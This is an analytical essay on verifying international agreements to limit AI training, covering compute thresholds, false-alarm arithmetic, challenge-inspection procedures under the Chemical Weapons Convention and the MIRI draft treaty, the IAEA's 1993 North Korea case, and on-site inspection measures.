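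Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 show how loosely computation and capability are now linked. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms, not just from more computing power, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. According to McCandlish, Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported a Californian AI safety law, but it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

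In *backslashN's Shortform*, one reader (backslashN, 2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A, for example, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. A reply pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The figures also do less damage to the MIRI draft than to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the draft's ban starts a hundred times lower. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 would need almost four months. Hidden clusters of a few dozen chips do not yet threaten such an agreement, but the margin shrinks every year.

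Replacing FLOP with another single number would not solve the problem. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss. This measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Better reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

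Drafters could lower the limits on a fixed schedule, but past trends are a poor guide for setting it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs as well as better algorithms can reduce loss, so the figure does not measure algorithmic progress alone. Still, someone drafting a schedule in 2025 would not have expected the acceleration.

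Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. However, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a laboratory could break such a rule without knowing it. They therefore keep FLOP limits and make them easy to change. The head of the technical body could tighten them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

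This flexibility complicates the definition of a breach, because a limit can drop while a lawful training run is under way. The fairest solution is to judge the run by the limit in force when it began and to let the technical body pause it. Continuing the run after an order to pause would then be the breach.

### How often an alarm is real

Even good checks produce mostly false alarms when real breaches are rare. Consider an illustrative calculation with made-up numbers. Monitors carry out 2,000 checks a year, and one of these concerns a site with a real breach. A check detects a real breach 80% of the time and raises a false alarm at an honest site 1% of the time. The 1,999 checks of honest sites produce about 20 false alarms, against an average of 0.8 real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

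0.8 / (0.8 + 20) ≈ 4%.

Of every 25 hosts with an alarm, 24 are innocent, even though the checks clear honest sites 99% of the time. A minister who hears the 99% figure could easily assume that an alarm means near-certain guilt.

Suppose the monitors now check every site with an alarm again, using a method of equal quality whose errors are independent of the first. On average 0.64 real alarms and 0.2 false ones remain, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to

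0.64 / (0.64 + 0.2) ≈ 76%.

The first alarm should therefore lead to a quick second check, such as a recount or a look at the repair records, before anyone makes an accusation. This adds only about 21 checks to the year's 2,000. But requiring both checks to raise an alarm lowers the chance of catching a real breach from 80% to 64%, which weakens deterrence. If the second check finds nothing, the chance of a breach is 0.8%, which is small but still 16 times that of a site picked at random, so monitors could return to that site sooner than planned.

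The jump from 4% to 76% depends on the two checks being independent, and often they will not be. If the host's list of serial numbers contains an error, a second team working from the same list will find the same chips missing. Suppose the second check just repeats the result of the first in some share of cases and is independent in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second check repeats the first | Real breaches confirmed per year | False alarms confirmed per year | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
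|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.66 | 2.2 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 10.1 | 7% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 20.0 | 4% |

A small overlap between the two checks removes most of the benefit of the second. The second check should therefore use different people, instruments and records where possible, for example by comparing the building's electricity use with the number of chips. A determined cheat may plan for both checks, so two all-clears are also weaker evidence of compliance than the arithmetic suggests.

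Some checks produce an estimate with a margin of error instead of a yes or no. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes into making AI more capable. Each report would list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. They think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If the same margin applied to the work of 20,000 H100s, it could conceal the output of 1,200 chips, which is enough to reach the computing threshold for the MIRI draft's ban in about ten days. A 3% discrepancy in such logs would therefore be weak evidence of a breach, although the same gap in a count of physical chips would need an explanation.

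### Who has to prove what

A host that declared 20,000 chips has the delivery notes and repair records for them, so it should have to account for all 20,000. But it cannot prove that it has no other chips anywhere in the country, so a government that suspects an undeclared site should have to produce some evidence for it. If the host fails to account for its declared chips, the consequence should be more inspection rather than an automatic finding of a serious breach, because the failure may be due to careless record-keeping.

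The standard of proof should also rise with the burden of the response. A 4% chance of a breach is enough to justify a recount, which burdens an honest host very little. Long, burdensome inspection should require that a breach be more likely than not, preferably based on two unrelated kinds of evidence. Even 76% would be low for sanctions, because almost one in four of the countries punished would be innocent. A third independent alarm would raise the probability above 99%, but monitors will rarely have three independent methods.

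The MIRI draft does not separate the standards this clearly. It allows a challenge inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and protective actions on "credible evidence" of them, and it defines neither term. A visit by inspectors and an air strike could therefore require nearly the same level of proof. Protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews each one, though its review may come after the strike.

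This matters more because the draft elsewhere requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above the limits is aiming for superintelligence. This assumption spares them an argument about motives that would be nearly impossible to settle. But it also puts an unauthorised medical model slightly over the limit in the same category as a secret superintelligence project, and the draft gives the developer no stated way to rebut it. A better rule would presume this aim at first and let the host disprove it by opening the training code and data to inspectors.

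### Evidence from national intelligence

Governments will often learn of a suspected site from their own spies and satellites before the monitors do. Scher and colleagues expect their technical body to depend mainly on such information. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which used intelligence from member states in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. After receiving intelligence about North Korea's undeclared plutonium production, the agency also sought a special inspection, meaning one beyond its routine visits.

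The accused state can hardly answer evidence it has not seen, but the accuser may lose a source by revealing that evidence. The accuser can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to the UN Security Council, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. A reasonable compromise is to let an intelligence report justify a request for clarification or a visit, but to require something the inspectors themselves have seen or measured before finding a breach. Reports from two friendly agencies should count as one piece of evidence if both rely on the same defector.

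The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which could discourage governments from sharing intelligence. If Japan reported a suspected site in China, China would receive the report and could clear the site before inspectors arrived. The draft separately protects whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed account can identify its source even without a name. An agreement that relies on intelligence would need to withhold such reports from the suspected state at least until inspectors had secured the site.

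### When a company breaks the rules

Private companies own most data centres but are not parties to treaties between states. In the War on the Rocks model, national law binds the companies and requires them to keep tamper-evident records. Under the MIRI draft, each party promises not to carry out forbidden training runs or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A government that discovers such a run must halt and report it.

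The word "permit" is open to dispute, since a government might say that it did not permit something it did not know about. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's act does not automatically count as an act of the state. A clause could instead grade the government's own conduct. The state's breach would be minor at most if officials discovered a secret run, stopped it and reported it within days, but serious if they knew and stayed silent. Governments that report promptly should receive clear credit, or they will have a reason to hide a company's breach.

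It can be hard to establish who knew about a breach. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives among the risks in company reports, and also internal conspiracies that the leadership does not know about. A chief executive may therefore believe a sworn statement that is false. A government can also use a supposedly rogue company as cover, though it would be hard to believe that a third run in the same country was rogue. Inspectors can start looking for the 600 chips before anyone establishes who knew.

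Companies can also divide a forbidden run among themselves. If ten of them each contributed 2 × 10²³ FLOP to the same model, each would stay well below the limit, but the model would use twice the limit. War on the Rocks treats a run spread across firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. Drafters can deal with the accounting by counting FLOP per model, whoever owns the chips. If the ten companies are in four countries, the clause also has to specify which government must explain the run, and whether the extra inspectors go to one country or all four.

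## Who or what sets off extra inspection

Even strong evidence of a breach is of little use unless someone has the power to send inspectors. A treaty can give this power to any party that requests an inspection, to the technical secretariat (the standing staff that runs the monitoring) or to a council of governments. It can also use an automatic trigger, which starts extra inspection as soon as a stated condition is met, without a vote or an accusation.

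Under a rule based on requests, the 600 missing chips would lead to extra inspection only if the rival government accused the host. That government might keep quiet because trade talks are going well, or complain about a gap of six chips because they are going badly. The secretariat knows the evidence best, but the same governments fund it. A council can give an inspection the support of many countries, if its members are willing to offend the host. An automatic trigger might send a team whenever a shortfall of more than 1% remains unexplained after five days. This requires no political courage, but the team would be sent whether the cause was a lost delivery note or a hidden building.

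Where governments vote on an inspection, the outcome can depend on whether votes are needed to start it or to stop it. Suppose that on a council of 41 governments, the size of the one that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, 14 want an inspection, 12 are close to the suspected state and oppose it, and 15 abstain because they trade with both sides. The inspection fails if it needs 21 votes to start, but goes ahead if it takes 31 votes to stop. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires 30 of 51 council votes to start an on-site inspection, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires votes only to stop one.

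### A state's request: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the convention's *Article IX*, any party can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. It sends the request at the same time to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the secretariat. The Council then has 12 hours in which three-quarters of all its members can vote to stop the inspection, but only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision, and the Council's discussions may not delay preparations for the inspection.

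The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the rest of the timetable. The accusing state must explain its concern and the information behind it, but can withhold the exact location until the Director-General must notify the host. The deadlines for an undeclared site are as follows.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The Director-General tells the host which site they will visit |
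| 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where it begins to monitor the exits |
| 108 hours | The host has given the team access inside the requested perimeter |

A host that gets the minimum notice can therefore keep inspectors out of the building for 120 hours without breaking any rule. At most kinds of declared site, the limit is about 39 hours: 12 hours' notice, 24 hours to reach the perimeter and up to three hours for a briefing.

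Much of the delay at an undeclared site comes from haggling over the perimeter. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, a policy paper for the Arms Control Association, points out that the host can reject the proposed perimeter, and that an inspection may therefore fail to reveal a covert programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a little stricter than this suggests. The host's alternative must contain the whole requested area, so haggling gains the host time but does not put a building off limits. The host and the inspectors negotiate separately over what the inspectors may see inside the building.

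The exit rules would need changing for AI. Inspectors can check goods vehicles as they leave, but they don't search staff or their private cars. That may be tolerable if the evidence is a chemical reactor, but someone could carry out a trained model on a drive in their pocket.

After the visit, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

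### Why no government has asked for one

No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997, when it entered into force, and July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW, which runs the convention's inspections, still trains for the procedure, but governments with suspicions have asked for ad hoc missions instead, for example in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain.

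Part of the explanation is harmless. In a chapter on the convention's first review conference in 2003, Mathews recounts that the United States had often raised its concerns privately with the government in question, and reported "great success". Britain had also sought clarification privately. A government with a clerical error to explain would much rather answer a letter than receive inspectors, and the accuser avoids the risk of an inspection that finds nothing.

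Syria is harder to explain this way. It joined the convention in 2013, and investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to Bashar al-Assad's government. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that Assad had also hidden dozens of chemical munitions from inspectors, who confirmed their discovery in May 2026, after his fall.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis of arms control data, that governments tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria's patron was Russia, which could not have vetoed a challenge inspection, because stopping one takes 31 votes. Russia's protection mattered more at the next stage, because binding United Nations sanctions need the approval of the Security Council, where Russia has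 a veto. In 2017 it used that veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed Assad. A government that asked for an inspection would have suffered diplomatically for making the accusation, and could have expected little to follow even if Syria was found guilty.

Some governments also preferred force. American-led airstrikes hit Syria on April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. The convention's five-day limit on access would have allowed an inspection to start within that week, although getting a team safely through a civil war might have taken longer.

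Disuse has probably led to further disuse. Masterson suggests that the lack of precedent may have led Assad to think he could keep some chemical weapons at little risk. The lack of precedent also makes the first request a bigger step than the treaty's negotiators intended, since the government that makes it will seem to be declaring an emergency. Practical arrangements have also suffered. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, as the convention requires, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas.

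Governments still stop at requests for clarification, the stage before a challenge inspection. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that parties had asked Sudan for clarification over alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. She was disappointed by the lack of detail her staff had received, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026).

### A secretariat's decision: North Korea in 1993

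The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can act without waiting for one government to accuse another. If the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job, the director general can ask for a special inspection, as Hans Blix did with North Korea in February 1993.

North Korea's inspection agreement had come into force the previous April. In its first declaration, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium of this kind turns into americium at a known rate, so chemists could work out when North Korea had separated it. They found signs of several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than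 it had declared, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The waste would have helped to settle this. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store it and that North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise. On February 9, Blix asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

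On February 25 the agency's Board of Governors, which had seen the American images, gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors. On March 12 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. On May 11 the Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained.

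North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, one day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past production. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the inspections that could have resolved the discrepancy. They were not due until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency never carried out its special inspection of the two sites.

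The secretariat's decision worked as a trigger. Routine sampling exposed a false declaration within a year, the head of the agency acted on it, and no government had to make the accusation. The Board backed him after 16 days. The process failed later, when a state willing to leave the treaty turned the inspectors away. But the secretariat was less independent than the procedure implies, because it needed American satellite images to know where to look and a vote by governments to give its request any weight. An agency monitoring China's data centres would depend on American intelligence in the same way, and China would point out that dependence.

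### A council vote: Article X of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which goes ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. Under Article X of their draft, however, the Executive Council must approve an inspection by consensus. A party can ask for an inspection, or an analysis by the technical body can prompt one. The Council then decides whether to request more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

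Once the Council has called for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search both people and vehicles leaving it. Searching people closes a gap in the convention that would let someone carry a model out in a coat pocket, although someone could still send it out over a network cable. Both the host and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. A party must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, unless the Council changes the number by consensus.

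The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and the draft does not exclude a member from a decision about itself. An inspection in either country therefore needs that country's consent. The Council could delegate the decision to the technical body, but each member can veto that body's decisions. Amending the treaty also takes consensus, as does finding that somebody has broken the rules, so a Council member would have to vote for its own enhanced inspection.

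Either country can also protect an ally. If the Council grows, each new member gets the same immunity and can block inspections of other countries. If each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to inspect a non-member, a council of two would approve the inspection 81% of the time and a council of five 59% of the time.

One can defend the rule as realistic. Neither country would open a secret military site because a council had outvoted it, and both might refuse to sign a treaty that required them to. Each also has other ways to check on its rival. Inspectors from both must be on site and give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and each country receives everything the technical body learns. But these inspectors work at declared sites, and challenge inspections are mainly meant for undeclared ones.

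Even if a great power would refuse inspection under either rule, the convention's rule makes keeping inspectors out a breach that other parties can record and respond to. Under Article X, the host can refuse by voting no, which doesn't breach the agreement.

The draft is more permissive about force than about inspection, because strikes and other protective actions do not need the Council's consent in advance. China could lawfully block an American visit to a data centre, and the United States could then bomb the data centre with some claim to be acting lawfully too. The Council's review of the strike would also require consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself.

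The convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote, which in a council of two would leave nobody to vote. If only the accused were excluded, the accuser would decide alone. That amounts to a right of inspection on request, and it may be more honest for the agreement to say so. Otherwise the drafters need a larger council or a secretariat that can act without a council.

The other terms have gaps too. The 24 hours begin only when the Council has decided, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding, whereas the convention gives its council 12 hours to object. A host could use its say over the team to reject the inspectors who know most about how chips are hidden, although lists agreed in advance would at least prevent a dispute on the day. The cap of 20 visits a year protects hosts from harassment, but it is tight, since the 2,000 checks in the earlier example produced about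 21 alarms a year. A host with something to hide might also set off alarms early in the year to use up the visits. It would be better not to count visits that uncover a breach or that follow an alarm the host caused on purpose.

### What older treaties chose

When an arms control agreement has only two parties, they have mostly preferred to inspect each other directly. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of such agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, though Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues attribute the same 99 to 31 agreements in *Who Watches?*. The parties do the inspecting themselves in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, while international bodies do just under half of the inspecting in the 38 multilateral ones.

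International bodies play a much larger role when someone suspects cheating. They run 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, but only 21% of all mechanisms. If each challenge verification counts as one mechanism, challenge verifications make up about 43% of the mechanisms run by international bodies, compared with 5% of those run by the parties themselves. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters in adversarial situations.

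That may be right, but 13 cases is a small sample, and a large treaty needs a secretariat for simpler reasons. The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention form more than 18,000 pairs, too many for each pair to arrange its own inspections. The database also records what treaties provide for, so a procedure that has never been used can count as much as one used every week.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scores agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. It gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The number of stages in a weapon's life that the checks cover comes next, along with whether inspections happen automatically or the other side can delay or reject them. The independence of the inspectors and the use of national satellites and sensors count for less.

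| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict checks because each had as much to offer and to fear as the other. Open Skies scored well for a lower-risk treaty because of its automatic triggers and depth of access.

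The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure the texts of agreements, not how much cheating inspectors caught. A high score also did not guarantee that an agreement would last. The United States left the Iran deal, and New START ended without a renewal. Still, the pattern is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, because they resemble the two superpowers more than the members of a large convention. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A permanent team like this can inspect without waiting for a trigger, at least at the building it is watching.

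### An automatic trigger

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way to start challenge inspections of undeclared buildings without an accuser. A monitoring network would combine data from power grids, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and telemetry that operators volunteer. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, regardless of the suspect's allies. The proposal comes from the two-day workshop and is still a sketch. It leaves the calibration of the triggers to later work, and the details could easily make it unworkable.

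Someone could stage an alarm. A government that wants its inspectors inside a rival's laboratory might forge export records to suggest that chips had gone there. A host could also set off alarms at its own innocent sites, by switching on idle machines at night, until the inspectors tired of finding nothing and used up their quota of visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention deters frivolous requests by reviewing them afterwards and sometimes charging the accuser for the inspection. This deterrent would not work if alarms triggered inspections automatically, because there would be no accuser to charge.

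A clause can make false alarms harder to stage by requiring two unrelated signals before a team travels, such as an unexplained rise in power use and a gap in the chip records. It can also make deliberate false alarms a breach. It has to count a missing data feed as an anomaly, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid extra inspection is to disconnect the feed. Much of the proposed data comes from the host or its companies, and an operator that volunteers telemetry will stop sending it once it would be incriminating.

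Calibration is harder. In an example with invented numbers, monitors read the power use of 1,000 declared sites every hour. At a compliant site, the readings vary around the expected level with a standard deviation of 2%, and each reading is independent of the last. The operator of one site with 20,000 H100s secretly adds 800 more, which raises the site's power use by 4%. Those 800 chips need about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

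| An alarm sounds when power exceeds the expected level by | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm on the first day | Chance of an alarm before the run is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 11,800 | 98% | over 99% |
| 8% | about 280 | 42% | over 99% |
| 10% | 2 or 3 | 3% | 38% |

A 6% threshold would keep inspectors travelling constantly, while a 10% threshold would raise few alarms and would probably miss the run. A threshold of 8% looks sensible only because the example assumes independent readings with a standard deviation of 2%. In practice, one heatwave can raise the cooling load at hundreds of sites on the same afternoon. If the true standard deviation were 2.5%, the 8% threshold would produce about 6,000 false alarms a year. Drafters should therefore not write the number into the treaty until monitors have run the system for some months with no consequences attached to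 its alarms. With hundreds of alarms a year, a second check should again come before any visit.

Governments could also override the trigger without voting on it. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member could veto the technical body's decision to send a team, and the Council could recall the body's head. Under other agreements, a host country could delay visas, or a large contributor could delay its payments. Dallafior warned in October 2026 that the OPCW might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

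No clause can prevent all of this, but one can make interference visible. It can bar changes to the thresholds while an alarm is open, require standing visas and fund the first visits in advance. It can also let governments stop an inspection only by a large majority and within hours, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Snapback sanctions similarly return unless a vote stops them. Politics can still affect an inspection that starts automatically, but the suspect's allies have to gather votes in public to stop it. If a vote were needed to start the inspection, they would only have to stay away.

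### The clock

These procedures also have to be fast enough to matter. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 16 H100s take two years, or about 730 days, to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP at which their ban begins. A cluster of 10,000 has 625 times as many chips, so it takes

730 days / 625 ≈ 1.17 days ≈ 28 hours.

The table compares this with the time each procedure allows, or took, before inspectors could enter. The last column gives the cluster size needed to complete one run in that time.

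| Procedure | Delay | Runs that 10,000 H100s could complete | Cluster that could complete one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, from the Council's decision to access | 24 hours | 0.9 | 11,700 H100s |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared sites, from notice to access | 39 hours | 1.4 | 7,200 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared sites, from notice to access | 120 hours | 4.3 | 2,300 |
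| Nuclear test ban, from request to the inspectors' arrival in the country | 6 days | 5.1 | 1,900 |
| North Korea, from the IAEA's request to the Security Council resolution, still without access | 91 days | 78 | 130 |

The 24-day limit on access in the Iran deal would have left time for about 20 runs.

The MIRI draft appears fastest partly because its delay is counted from the latest starting point, after the Council has agreed. If the Council took two days to agree, the total delay would be 72 hours, long enough for 10,000 chips to complete two and a half runs. The figures for the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise leave out the time needed to assemble a team and fly it to the host country.

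A cheat would also start the forbidden run before the procedure began, whereas all the delays are counted as if both started together. Detection may well take longer than the procedure itself. If monitors need a week to notice a hidden cluster and then the convention's 120 hours to get inside, any cluster of more than about 970 H100s will have finished the run.

A cheat would more likely use a smaller cluster, because 10,000 chips would be hard to hide. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost 12 days to finish the run. Under the convention's timetable, inspectors would arrive just in time to interrupt it if the alarm came within the first six days and someone sent the team at once. If a council had to agree first, they would probably arrive too late. None of these procedures would reliably stop a run on 10,000 hidden chips. Inspectors could still find the chips and perhaps the logs, but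 by then the operator could have copied the model to another country.

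## What the extra inspection consists of

The agreement has to specify what inspectors may do once they reach the host country. Most proposals combine some of six measures, which the table lists roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals to the other side | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent visits | Missing or extra chips, broken seals | What the chips compute | Number and type of chips, layout of the building | Yes |
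| Shorter notice | Things the host would otherwise move | Files that staff can delete in minutes | Whatever the host has no time to cover | Yes, with visas and landing rights in place |
| Resident inspectors | Deliveries, removals, activity at odd hours | Data sent over a cable, other sites | Working patterns, suppliers, staff | Yes, though special equipment takes longer |
| Wider access to logs and staff | The purpose of the work, false explanations | Forged logs, work that nobody recorded | Research methods, plans, code | Yes, with little protection for secrets |
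| Rerunning declared workloads | False accounts of what declared chips did | Undeclared chips | Code, data and models, unless both sides trust the machine | Only in a crude form |
| Visits to undeclared sites | Hidden chips | Sites that nobody suspects | Possibly military secrets | Yes, if the host opens the door |

### Extra visits and shorter notice

Extra visits to a declared data centre can be brief, because inspectors do not have to count every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, and rates such counts as feasible within a year. Suppose inspectors pick 100 entries at random from the declared list of 20,000 and look for those chips. If 600 are missing, the chance that all 100 are in place is

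0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the sample exposes the shortfall 95% of the time. If only 60 are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 1,000 to do as well. The sample shows that chips are missing but gives only a rough idea of how many, so a full count should follow.

The frequency of counts matters because an operator could remove chips after one count and return them before the next. Between quarterly counts, it could complete four forbidden training runs elsewhere on 600 H100s. Weekly counts would leave too little time for even one run. The operator could still save a half-trained model and continue later, but it would have to move the chips out and back every week, and each trip would risk detection.

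Shorter notice makes it harder to bring the chips back in time. It also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the host has less time to wipe a whiteboard or close a screen. If the notice is shorter than about a day, inspectors have to live nearby, since the flight from Beijing to Washington alone takes some 14 hours.

### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had to distinguish a lawful product from a banned one that looked much like it, as data centre inspectors would. They lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspections, their second stages differed in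 length by 20 centimetres.

The American inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and look inside its canister. These checks were few, but the Soviet side could not know in advance which missiles the inspectors would pick.

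Soviet inspectors at the rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, had less to look for, because the plant had stopped making the banned motors in 1987. Washington opened it to inspection for reciprocity. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, and the Soviet team began with a tape measure and a measuring rod. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* called this a striking contrast with the American taste for advanced equipment.

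That equipment caused the most serious dispute. The Americans planned to scan the railcars with a large imaging system called CargoScan, which was still not working a year after the treaty came into force. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who had not yet accepted the operating procedures, moved three missile-carrying railcars out of the plant without a scan. The Americans opened one canister, checked the other two railcars by hand and protested. Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning had begun by the end of the month. The treaty helped by giving the inspectors a cruder check to fall back on. An AI agreement needs a similar fallback, such as a right to count chips by hand whenever a sensor fails or the host objects to its use.

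American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for more than two decades. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the last of them, by then working under the START I treaty, would leave that December. Rivals can evidently tolerate resident inspectors for a long time. However, both countries had accepted them in equal numbers when they signed the treaty, as part of baseline inspection. Enhanced inspection would instead require a country to admit inspectors after it was caught cheating.

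A resident team also sees only the site where it lives. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes Russia's later violation, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. Inspectors watching for ballistic missiles at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if they had still been there.

Chips are harder to monitor than missiles. At first, the Soviet team at Magna could let through any cargo shorter than 3.68 metres, but an H100 fits in a rucksack. Resident inspectors at a data centre would therefore have to search bags as well as monitor network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of the gates as feasible within two years, since existing fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can use them.

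### Logs, staff and Whole-Lab Inspection

Resident inspectors at the gate can tell that chips have not been moved, but not how they are being used. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, propose sending inspectors inside. Under this plan, called Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine the hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

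This would allow much more specific rules than a limit on FLOP. Inspectors could look at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were for research into more capable AI. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or restrict the skills that a company trains into a finished model. To find hidden projects outside the companies, governments would rely mainly on supply-chain and electricity data, much as in the MIRI draft.

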